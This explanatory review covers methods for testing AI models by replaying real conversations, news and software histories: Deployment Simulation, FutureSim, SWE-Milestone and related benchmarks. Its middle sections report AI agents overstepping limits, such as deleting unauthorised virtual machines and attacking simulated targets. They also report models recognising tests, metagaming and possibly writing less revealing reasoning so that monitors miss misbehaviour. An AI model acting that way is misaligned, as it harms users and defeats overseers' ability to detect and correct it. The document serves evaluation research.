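A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with three rates for GPT-5.4:

- A is the forecast, with GPT-5.4 continuing conversations that people had with GPT-5.2.
- B is the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations that people had with GPT-5.4, in the same simulation.
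- C is GPT-5.4's real rate.

The whole error is then the product of two parts:

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

The first part reflects the change of prefixes, because the model and the simulation are the same in A and B. The second reflects environment fidelity, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same in B and C. The two parts can also cancel. If the old prefixes double the rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast will be correct by luck.

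Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change of prefixes can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software than real users are served by, and they have since corrected this.

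This is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own simulation more easily than it can predict what users will do. But the four models were successive versions of one product. Users could make new kinds of requests of a model with very different abilities, and the old prefixes would then be less useful for predicting its behavior.

Rates also changed while the same model was in use. For the typical category, they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. This suggests that testers should use the most recent conversations. However, OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

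The developer can calculate B only after the release. Before the release, the developer can run the old model through a simulation of its own deployment, as Google's engineers did to check their simulations of storage systems. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar faults, and several errors in the second group were too large to be noise.

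### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this *evaluation awareness* has already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. Using prefixes from real conversations should reduce the problem, because most of the text is then real.

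Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave each transcript to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test, and separately for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
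|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The copies classified about 99% to 100% of transcripts from every conventional test as tests, including two private sets not shown here. They relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. This is unsurprising for a mathematics competition, which nobody had tried to disguise. The tests for scheming are a more telling comparison, since they are of little use if the model behaves well only because it has recognised them.

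The 5% of real conversations that the copies mistook for tests came largely from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Ivanov, who developed a set of scheming tests called LURE, argues that such suspicion in real use is acceptable as long as the model can't tell tests from real use. The simulation did well by that standard, because the copies took simulated and real conversations for tests at almost the same rate. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations with people. An unreleased model has to continue its predecessor's, and might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

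### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A single turn by a coding agent can include hundreds of tool calls, such as reading files, running programs and querying online services. Each result affects what the agent does next, so the test has to be closed-loop. Rebuilding every service as it was during the original conversation would often be impossible. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live services would be dangerous, because it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

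Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. It is the counterpart of learned traffic in a driving simulator. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex, and gave the simulator four aids:

- The original session. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it can receive the same result, including any failure of the service at the time. This is useful because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. It becomes less useful as the new agent diverges from the log.
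- The code as it was at that moment, in an isolated container. The simulator can run the agent's commands there and return the actual output, as long as they don't need a network.
- A searchable database of calls and responses from other sessions, which shows what each tool's answers usually look like.
- Read-only access to online services, so that it can look up information but can't change anything.

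A judge based on GPT-5.4 assessed realism by reading the beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and picking the one it thought was real. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The judge may have been too easy to fool. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and the team had revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to make its output more convincing, although they also strengthened the judge. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it chose the simulated ending in 42% of cases. That is still close to guessing, but the newer judge could find some differences.

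The simulator's answers can also be convincing but wrong. It might invent a believable list of files when the real folder held something else, and an agent that deletes files would then face a different decision. This matters less for an average rate over thousands of sessions than for a single case. When GPT-5.4 went through a simulation of its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. That is better evidence than the judge's opinion, because the test is meant to forecast these rates. But the sample included only sessions for which the team had the complete state of the code, so it may underrepresent work that depends on outside systems.

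### Use in decisions about new models

OpenAI has continued to use the method in its system cards. In April 2026 it called the simulation of GPT-5.5 experimental and warned of significant biases in some estimates. By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the earlier forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. The method's main attraction is that anyone with the data can check the forecasts after a release, but this did not happen for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it will make such checks a priority.

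Real use gives some support to the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The simulation predicted an increase in severe misbehaviour over GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when its employees used the model. "Severe" means that a reasonable user would not expect the action and would strongly object to it. In one real case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those.

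The next model, GPT-6 Astra, seems to do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes running both models on the same 54,218 Codex tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, but there are two reasons to be careful about interpreting it.

The first is that Astra suspected a test more often. It mentioned one in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so part of the difference may be that Astra is more suspicious in general. Still, the close match that Williams and colleagues found in ordinary chats doesn't seem to extend fully to agents with simulated tools. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. This makes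 awareness a less likely explanation, though Astra may have had suspicions it didn't write down. Awareness was more common in invented tests. The research organisation Apollo Research found it in 41% of Astra's runs in its own test scenarios at one of the higher reasoning settings.

The other reason is that the monitor reads the chain of thought, and Astra's is less revealing. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning and better at controlling what it writes. So part of the reduction could be due to the monitor missing misbehaviour. The monitor is more likely to miss subtle deception than deleted data, which it can detect from the agent's actions. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the developers of Deployment Simulation, as "deeply worried" about the trend. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an independent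 organisation that tests AI models, had warned that far fewer signs of misbehaviour in a later model could be a reason for more concern, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It added that ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

The 54,218 tasks were also ordinary work by OpenAI's employees, and replaying everyday coding would rarely put a model in the kind of situation that the UK's AI Security Institute simulated. The institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets, such as open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour on a real network could differ.

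### Public conversations for outside testers

Only a chatbot's developer has access to users' recent conversations with it, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators gave people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats.

Predictions using 100,000 WildChat prefixes were off by an average factor of 2.44 for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat predictions were correct about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is probably not accurate enough for a regulator to base a decision on.

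*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined five OpenAI models in more detail. The WildChat rates correlated with the real-world rates at 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. The old conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real-world one, even though the models in the original conversations did not have this fault. But for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting, so they contained little that could test an agent.

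Outside testers usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty was about three times as large, presumably because a grader needs to know that the model was unsure.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether anything in each reply was misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations about high-stakes situations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Everyday faults may be a good indicator of dangerous ones. They also consider a less welcome explanation, that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults too.

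The judge, an OpenAI model, might also favour replies from other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Nobody has compared the WildChat results for the other three companies' models with their real rates of misbehaviour, which only those companies could measure.

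## Replaying the news to test forecasting agents

FutureSim, which Goel and colleagues released in May 2026, replays three months of news to test forecasting agents. An agent's private forecasts don't change the news that follows, so the replay doesn't have the problem of diverging from the log. But information from after the simulated date can reach the agent in several ways, and three months of news show only one of the ways events could have gone.

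### When a forecast changes events

A forecast can change events if people act on it. When a well-known analyst predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

Trading on a forecast can change events even if the forecast stays secret. Suppose an agent forecasts a 60% chance of an event, and a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 40 cents. On a small purchase, the agent expects to earn 20 cents per contract. If it buys so many that the price climbs steadily to 60 cents, it pays 50 cents on average and expects to earn only 10 cents per contract. Other traders may also react to the rising price, and a log of the old prices doesn't include those reactions.

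This matters for trading on forecasts, one of the uses that Goel and colleagues suggest. They compared agents' forecasts with prices on the prediction market Polymarket. GPT 5.5 was ahead of the market on some questions, including the winner of the Super Bowl, and well behind it on others, such as the Grammy awards. They suggest that being ahead could bring large profits. The replay can show that a forecast was good, but not what a large trade based on it would have earned. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends that trading tests include conservative models of costs and market impact, which have the same role as simulated drivers in a traffic test.

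### How FutureSim works

Goel and colleagues built the test and ran it as follows:

1. They took more than 10,000 articles that Al Jazeera published in the first quarter of 2026 and had a language model write short-answer questions from them, worded as if nobody knew the answer yet. One example is "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?" After several rounds of filtering, 330 questions remained, with answers that became known between 1 January and 28 March.
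2. They assembled 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources. About 7.12 million were available to the agent when the simulation began on 24 December 2025, and the other 244,000 arrived day by day.
3. On each simulated day, the agent can search the archive, run programs and write notes. The environment itself adds only two actions, which are to submit a forecast and to move on to the next day. A forecast consists of up to five possible answers with probabilities that sum to at most 1.
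4. When the agent moves on, the environment adds the new day's articles, reveals the answers to any questions that have just resolved, and gives the agent its scores on them.
5. Another language model, DeepSeek V3.2, decides whether a submitted answer means the same as the correct one.

All the questions are open from the start, and the agent chooses which ones to work on. GPT 5.5 took about 3,700 turns in a single run. A mistake in January can therefore still affect the agent in March through its old forecasts and notes. Testing each question separately cannot reveal this dependence.

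### The Brier skill score

Accuracy in FutureSim is the share of questions on which the agent's most probable answer is correct. The *Brier skill score* also takes the probabilities into account. For one question it is

score = 1 − Σ (p − y)²

where the sum runs over every answer the agent named, plus the correct answer if the agent left it out. Here p is the probability the agent gave to an answer, and y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Certainty in the correct answer scores 1, certainty in a wrong one scores −1, and giving no forecast scores 0.

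Goel and colleagues use the Super Bowl as an example, which the Seattle Seahawks won. An agent that gave the Seahawks 55%, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10% would score

1 − (0.55 − 1)² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725

An agent that gave the Chiefs 55%, the Bills 20%, the Seahawks 15% and the 49ers 10% would score −0.075, although the winner was on its list.

A negative average is a sign of overconfidence, however hard the questions are. Suppose an agent names one answer with probability p, and the true chance that it is correct is q. It scores 2p − p² if the answer is correct and −p² otherwise, so its expected score is

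q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

The expected score is highest, at q², when p = q, and is negative when p is more than twice q. An agent that is right 20% of the time and states 20% confidence scores 0.04 per question on average, while an equally accurate agent that states 50% confidence scores −0.05.

### Results from spring 2026

Goel and colleagues tested five models in existing *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. GPT 5.5 ran in Codex, Qwen3.6 Plus in OpenCode, and Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 in Claude Code. GPT 5.5 did best by a wide margin, with a final accuracy of 25%. The three models with public weights (DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen) ended with negative Brier skill scores, so they would have scored better by making no forecasts.

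The 25% also reflects how Goel and colleagues chose the questions. They removed those that models could answer confidently from news up to June 2025. On 229 of the remaining 330 questions, no run of any of the four best models got the final answer right. Comparing agents' scores is therefore more informative than looking at the scores on their own.

All the agents became more accurate over the three months. Each day's figure covers all 330 questions, using the forecasts the agent held that day, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the improvement. But the agents' probabilities did not always improve. Qwen's Brier skill score fell in its standard harness. Even GPT 5.5 gave a probability of at least 50% to its top answer in 27% of the cases where that answer turned out to be wrong.

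Goel and colleagues then changed what GPT 5.5 had to work with:

| What GPT 5.5 had | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| News arriving daily, forecasts revised over three months | 24.8% |
| No articles after the first day | 17.9% |
| Each question on its own, one day before it resolved | 31.2% |
| The same, but with a single search | about 16% |

Even without new articles, GPT 5.5 kept revising its forecasts and became more confident, and its Brier skill score ended below zero.

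On the day before each question resolved, both agents had access to the same articles, but the agent that worked through the whole period answered about 21 fewer questions correctly than the agent that got the questions one at a time. It may have stuck to its earlier forecasts or neglected some questions because it had so many to track. The comparison can't separate these explanations. Giving the agent one question at a time also did little to improve the Brier skill score, so its probabilities were not much better overall, even though it answered more questions correctly.

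Another experiment provides better evidence that agents stick to earlier forecasts. Goel and colleagues started every agent with Qwen's initial forecasts, the worst of the five sets. The agents could see that these forecasts were scoring below zero as questions resolved, but none, including GPT 5.5, got back to zero by the end.

The harness made a large difference to scores. Goel and colleagues built one that clears the model's working context every day, requires the model to update its notes before moving on, and keeps separate notes for each question. With this harness, the models that had started below zero finished above zero. All three models they tested without memory did worse. A FutureSim score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and a poor score may be partly due to the harness. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped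 through the rest, until Goel and colleagues added instructions to keep updating.

OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so these results are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

### How the future gets into the test

A model may have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that this date is not a guarantee. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 normally denied knowing of any meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. It is safest to use only events after the model's release date, because the model can't know about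 them unless the developer adds them to its instructions.

Even partial knowledge of the outcome can inflate a score. Suppose an honest forecast gives 40% to an event that then happens. Its squared error is 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show this effect with a general formula in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

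The usual check is to compare a model's results on questions from before and after its cutoff. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) did this with their own forecasting questions. Without tools, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of 120 questions correctly, but only 52.7% of the 55 that opened after its August 2025 cutoff. They consider this the clearest evidence that memorised facts had inflated the score.

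That conclusion seems too strong. The figures imply that GPT-5.4 got about 83% of the other 65 questions right. But those questions only had to open before August 2025. Most questions in WorldReasoner resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, so GPT-5.4 can't have memorised the answers to all 65. Some may just have been easier. Gemini 3 Pro got 66.7% of the questions that opened after its January 2025 cutoff right, almost as high as GPT-5.4's supposedly inflated score.

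Zhang and Stadie found that the check can fail even when leakage is impossible. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, relative to a human crowd. Models know a lot about the months just before their cutoff, and this knowledge gradually goes out of date, which affects the scores in the same way as memorisation. Zhang and Stadie proved that forecasts and outcomes alone aren't enough to tell the two effects apart.

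A tester can separate legitimate knowledge from memorised outcomes by using information from outside the test. One method is to look for a sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memorised outcomes stop at that date. Another is to compare the model with one whose earlier cutoff means its training data can't contain any of the answers. When Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff and no significant leakage in five models that had failed the usual check. The methods could still have missed small amounts.

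Search engines are another source of leakage because their date filters are unreliable. Goel and colleagues first tried the search service Brave. On the simulated date of 30 January 2026, an agent searched for the favourites in the Olympic women's downhill, with results limited to earlier dates. Brave returned a page dated 9 January that named the winners of the 8 February race.

Even when a date filter works perfectly, the ranking of search results can reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Every page may have been old, but the ranking seemed to reflect information from after the date limit.

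Editors also change articles without changing the date. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of past share prices. Its address and indexed date stay the same while its table grows every day, so an agent asked to forecast Apple's highest share price on 23 January can look up the answer.

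Finally, whoever writes or selects the questions may know the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a tester in 2025 who uses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The tester can include the question only if its answer is already known. The Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026, so an agent that knows the test takes place in 2025 can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way.

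Questions written from news articles are also biased towards events that happened, because journalists mostly report those. An agent asked about Nepal's new prime minister can infer that Nepal is getting one. The agent in FutureSim also sees each question's resolution date, which Goel and colleagues set with hindsight as the earliest day anyone could have inferred the answer. They report that DeepSeek lost points by predicting non-events such as "no new appointment". Some of those forecasts may have been sensible when they were made, and the test may have penalised them because journalists rarely write about appointments that weren't made.

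### Three sets of remedies

FutureSim, WorldReasoner and Agentic Time Machine deal with these problems differently.

| Source of leakage | FutureSim | WorldReasoner | Agentic Time Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | All questions resolve after the models' cutoffs | Leaves out questions that opened before a model's cutoff | Questions resolved between January and May 2026 |
| Late or edited pages | News archive with copies saved at the time | Stored articles, filtered by date | Live web pages, checked by a language model |
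| Hindsight in the questions | Written afterwards, then filtered | Generated from news or taken from Polymarket | Taken from live forecasting contests and markets |

FutureSim's archive comes from Common Crawl News, which saves a copy of each article with the date it was collected, so later edits don't change the archived text. The agent runs in a closed environment with no web access and can open only the folders up to the simulated date. The model that ranks search results finished training in mid-2025, so its rankings can't reflect which articles became important in 2026. This is the most thorough protection of the three against leaks through search. Goel and colleagues did not measure how much leakage remained, so the evidence for this protection is mainly its design and the failure of Brave. The archive lacks social media, which they think is one reason GPT 5.5 reacted to news about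 Nepal later than the market did.

To reduce hindsight in the questions, Goel and colleagues had GPT 5.5 search the web for the earliest date each answer was clear. One question was which country a health agency would review for measles alongside the United States in April 2026. The agency named Mexico in January, but the answer was already fairly obvious in November 2025, so the researchers discarded the question. This check removes questions whose answers were available too early, but the remaining questions still hint that something happened.

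WorldReasoner has 345 questions and a store of 14,141 articles. Its "Temporal Gateway" hides everything dated on or after the simulated day. The weighted average accuracy across six models was 58.7% without tools and 68.8% when the agents could search through the gateway. It rose to 74.7% when Chi and colleagues moved the simulated date to the day before the outcome, and to 88.8% on today's web, where agents could look up the answer. We would expect these increases if the gateway works, but we would also expect them if it had a small leak. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway can miss leaks within a single day.

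The choice of articles could also hint at the outcome. Chi and colleagues gathered evidence for each question after it had resolved, and about 63% of the articles that searching agents cited came from that evidence. If many articles are in the store because they turned out to be important, even an old article's presence is a clue, and the agent has less irrelevant news to search through than a real forecaster would.

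Agentic Time Machine lets agents use the live web but filters the results with a language model. The model is given the question, the cutoff date and the correct answer, and it removes anything that is dated after the cutoff or gives the answer away. On 61 past questions from FutureX, a live forecasting contest, the filter lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100. GPT-5.4's score fell from 64 to 33.

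Chai and colleagues checked the filter's decisions by hand, because a filter that blocked everything would also lower scores. In 150 search outputs, it missed 2 of 26 leaks. In 150 page visits, it caught all 41 leaks but blocked 14 of the 109 harmless pages. Google had dated one of the missed search results to 2019, but the result's text named the most popular film of mid-March 2026, which was the answer.

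Missing 2 leaks in 26 matters because an agent performs many searches for each question. If the agent encounters ten leaking results and the filter misses each one independently at that rate, at least one gets through 55% of the time.

Chai and colleagues argue that blocking harmless pages only makes the agent search for longer. But these errors may also bias the evidence, because the filter has access to the answer. It blocked an article in *Variety* that predicted an Oscar nomination for *Bugonia*, on the grounds that this strongly implied the correct answer. An article that predicted the opposite would probably have passed. The filter may therefore remove good forecasts more often than bad ones and leave the agent with worse evidence than was available at the time.

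The best evidence for the filter is that filtered scores correlate at 0.92 with scores in the live contest. The correlation is based on 11 runs from only five systems, and the live scores come from a single week. This suggests that filtered scores can separate strong systems from weak ones, but not that they can rank similar ones.

FutureSim's approach seems the safest for comparing agents, because every agent gets the same saved archive. Agentic Time Machine is closer to how people would use an agent, and it has the advantage that people wrote its questions before the outcome. A tester could combine the two by putting questions from live contests into a saved archive. FutureSim allows this, since its questions and articles can be replaced.

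### One quarter is one history

If the 330 questions were independent, an accuracy of 25% would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. But 169 are about international politics, diplomacy or war, and all 330 come from the same three months, so a single event may decide many answers. If 30 questions depend on whether a ceasefire holds, an agent that always assumes it will hold gets all 30 right or all 30 wrong, a difference of 9 points in accuracy. The test's effective sample size is therefore smaller than 330, meaning it provides less information than 330 independent questions would.

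Linked questions also reward gambling, as Paleka and colleagues point out. Suppose 100 questions depend on an election that could go either way. A careful agent gives each answer 50% and gets a Brier skill score of 0.5 on every question, whoever wins. Another agent picks a winner and answers every question with certainty, scoring 1 on all of them if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Its expected score is 0, but it beats the careful agent half of the time. The Brier skill score rewards honest probabilities on average over many possible histories, but the test contains only one, so if many agents enter and some of them gamble, the top-ranked agent will probably be a gambler that was lucky.

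Goel and colleagues ran each agent three times. Repeated runs show how much an agent's forecasts vary by chance, for example because it searched for different things. They do not show how the agent would have scored if the ceasefire had collapsed, because the ceasefire holds in every run. Averaging a thousand runs would give a very precise estimate of the agent's score on the first quarter of 2026, but no more information about how it would do in another quarter.

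Goel and colleagues report error bands that have the same limitation. They repeatedly drew questions at random from the 330, took the result of a random run for each, and measured how much the average varied. This treats the questions as independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty. Drawing whole groups of related questions would be better, but somebody would have to decide which questions belong together, and all the groups would still come from the same quarter.

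Results from live contests suggest that a system's rank depends on the test period. The forecasting system that Chai and colleagues entered in FutureX came fourth, second, first and sixth in four consecutive weeks. Chance in the outcomes could explain these changes, but the questions also changed every week and some of the competitors probably did too.

Replaying more quarters would help, but a tester can't simply go back to earlier ones, because the models were trained on text about them. Newer models have later cutoffs, so the first quarter of 2026 will become unusable for them too. A tester who wants ten clean quarters would have to wait two and a half years and keep testing the same model as it becomes outdated. The methods of Zhang and Stadie might make some older quarters usable by estimating how much leakage has raised the scores, but the correction would add uncertainty.

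## Replaying software histories to test coding agents

A coding agent's mistake stays in the program and can spoil its next task, whereas a wrong forecast doesn't change the next day's news. Most coding tests can't detect this effect because they start every task from code that human developers wrote. Four tests from 2026 instead take a series of changes from a real project's history and have the agent make each one on top of its own earlier work. Agents do worse this way, mainly because they build on mistakes they haven't noticed. But the project's maintainers asked for those changes based on human-written code, and they might have asked for different ones if they had been looking at the agent's code.

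### Isolated and continuous tasks

Open-source projects keep a complete log of their development. Each entry, called a *commit*, is one saved change to the code. A *release* is a version the developers publish for users, often after hundreds of commits. Most projects also have automated tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should.

SWE-bench, the best-known coding test built from such logs, uses *isolated tasks*. The tester restores a project to its state just before a developer fixed a reported problem, gives the agent the report, and runs hidden tests on the agent's solution. *Fail-to-pass* tests, which fail before the developer's change and pass after it, check whether the agent fixed the problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests, which pass both before and after the change, check whether the agent broke existing behaviour. The tester then discards the agent's work, so the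 next task also starts from human code.

In a *continuous* test, each task builds on the agent's own work from earlier tasks. A series of isolated tasks instead restores the human's code after each one, so the agent never has to deal with the results of its earlier decisions. The difference is much like that between closed-loop and open-loop driving tests.

### From commits to milestones

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) first had to decide how large each task should be. Single commits are too fine, because many only correct a typo while a few contain most of the work. Their order is also partly accidental, so a commit may be unrelated to the one before it. Releases are too coarse, because a task covering a whole release combines hundreds of commits and loses the dependencies among them.

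Deng and colleagues therefore grouped commits into *milestones*, each of which delivers one coherent piece of functionality. They recorded which milestones need which others in a graph, with an arrow from each milestone to those that build on it. They built the graph as follows, with Claude Opus 4.5 making most of the judgments:

1. Collect the commits between two releases and drop those that change only documentation, build settings and the like. For each remaining commit, find the earlier commits that wrote the lines it edits.
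2. Pick out "seed" commits that start a new piece of work, usually fewer than 20. Add related commits to each seed, based on shared files, dates and linked discussions.
3. Draw the arrows. Most follow from the edited lines, and the model looks for others, such as a milestone that calls a function from an earlier one.
4. Split milestones that are too large and merge those that are too small.

To make the regrouped history run, Deng and colleagues apply the commits in an order that follows the arrows, which may differ from the developers' original order. If a commit doesn't fit, an agent adds a missing arrow or moves the commit to another milestone. For each milestone, another agent builds a container, a packaged copy of the code with the libraries and settings it needs. The code must compile, and the testing software must find the tests. Deng and colleagues also run all the tests three times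 and remove those with inconsistent results.

Some of the history was lost. The testing software found 3,563 of the 4,090 tests it should have found, or 87.1%. For the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the finished graph contains 201 of the 373 commits that a human annotator included. It omits 39% of the small independent bug fixes, because the process favours commits that are closely connected to others. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It probably makes errors spread more in the test than in ordinary maintenance, where more tasks are unrelated.

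A language model wrote the agent's instructions from the developers' code and the hidden tests. People then checked the instructions for missing requirements and for hints about the solution, and revised them for 71% of the milestones.

The test has 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages. On average, the developers' own solution to a milestone changes 570 lines in 27 files. An agent works through each project in one long session. It receives each milestone after submitting solutions to the earlier milestones on which that one depends, whether or not those solutions work. A complete run costs about $500 with Claude Opus 4.5.

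### The score, and how far it falls

The score for a milestone combines two quantities:

recall = fixed / required

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

Here "required" is the number of fail-to-pass tests, "fixed" is how many of them the agent got to pass, and "broken" is the number of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

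Suppose a milestone has the average number of tests, 17 fail-to-pass and about 6,200 pass-to-pass. An agent that fixes 12 and breaks none has a recall of 0.71, a precision of 1 and a score of 0.83. If it also breaks 40 old tests, precision drops to 13/53, or 0.25, and the score drops to 0.36. Those 40 tests are only 0.6% of the old ones, so a low score doesn't mean that most of the program has stopped working.

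Agents scored over 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code. In the continuous test, the best result was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness. No agent passed all the tests for more than 13.37% of the milestones. The largest fall was on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93.2% to 21.1%.

The 80% figure partly reflects how Deng and colleagues built the test. To make sure the milestones were solvable, they had an agent attempt each one starting from the developers' code, and added missing details to the instructions until leading models typically reached 80% to 90%. The isolated score is therefore better evidence that the instructions were good enough than of how well agents handle ordinary requests. The instructions were the same in both settings, though, so the fall still needs an explanation.

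### New features accumulate, and so do old faults

Deng and colleagues looked for the explanation by adding up recall and precision from one milestone to the next. If a running total rises in a straight line, each milestone adds about as much as the one before. If it flattens, the later milestones add very little. They described the running total with the curve

y = a(1 − e^(−bx))

where x is progress through the project and a is the ceiling that the total approaches. A small b gives an almost straight line and a large b gives early flattening.

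Total recall rose almost linearly, especially for the strongest models, while total precision flattened for every model. Agents thus kept implementing new features at about the same rate, but more and more of the program's existing behaviour was wrong. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents fail to prevent *regressions*, failures in something that used to work.

Deng and colleagues traced individual failures of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that inherited failures made up a growing share towards the end. This supports the explanation that precision declines because old faults remain and count against every later milestone, rather than because agents keep breaking new things.

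Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence for this in *FEATUREARC*. They gave ten agents 73 features to build, each in two to ten stages. On average, agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs, but the whole feature worked at the end in only 28.5%. After passing a stage, agents passed the next stage's fail-to-pass tests 70.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% after failing one. The gap was almost as large when they compared agents on the same stage of the same feature (72.6% against 29.0%), so hard features can't explain most of it. Weaker agents are more likely to fail both stages, which probably explains some of the remaining gap.

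By comparison, among runs in which the new feature worked at the end, only 3.3% had broken something that existed before the agent started. This figure excludes runs in which the new feature failed, and the features average fewer than four stages, so it may understate the damage over a long project. But it suggests that agents' main problem is that they build on faults they never repaired.

### The same task from two histories

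The isolated and continuous scores in SWE-Milestone come from settings that differ in more than the inherited code. In the continuous setting, the agent has also been through a long session, which could help it by making it familiar with the project, or could confuse it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, varied only the code.

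Pan and colleagues' test, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes, taken from 50 Python projects. The agent does the later tasks twice, once starting from the developers' version of the earlier changes and once from its own. Both runs have the same instructions, limits and hidden tests, and each task begins in a fresh session. Before the evaluation, Pan and colleagues applied the developers' own changes in order and checked that all the earlier tests kept passing, except in six sequences where a later change had deliberately made some tests obsolete. If an earlier test fails during the evaluation, the fault must be in the agent's code.

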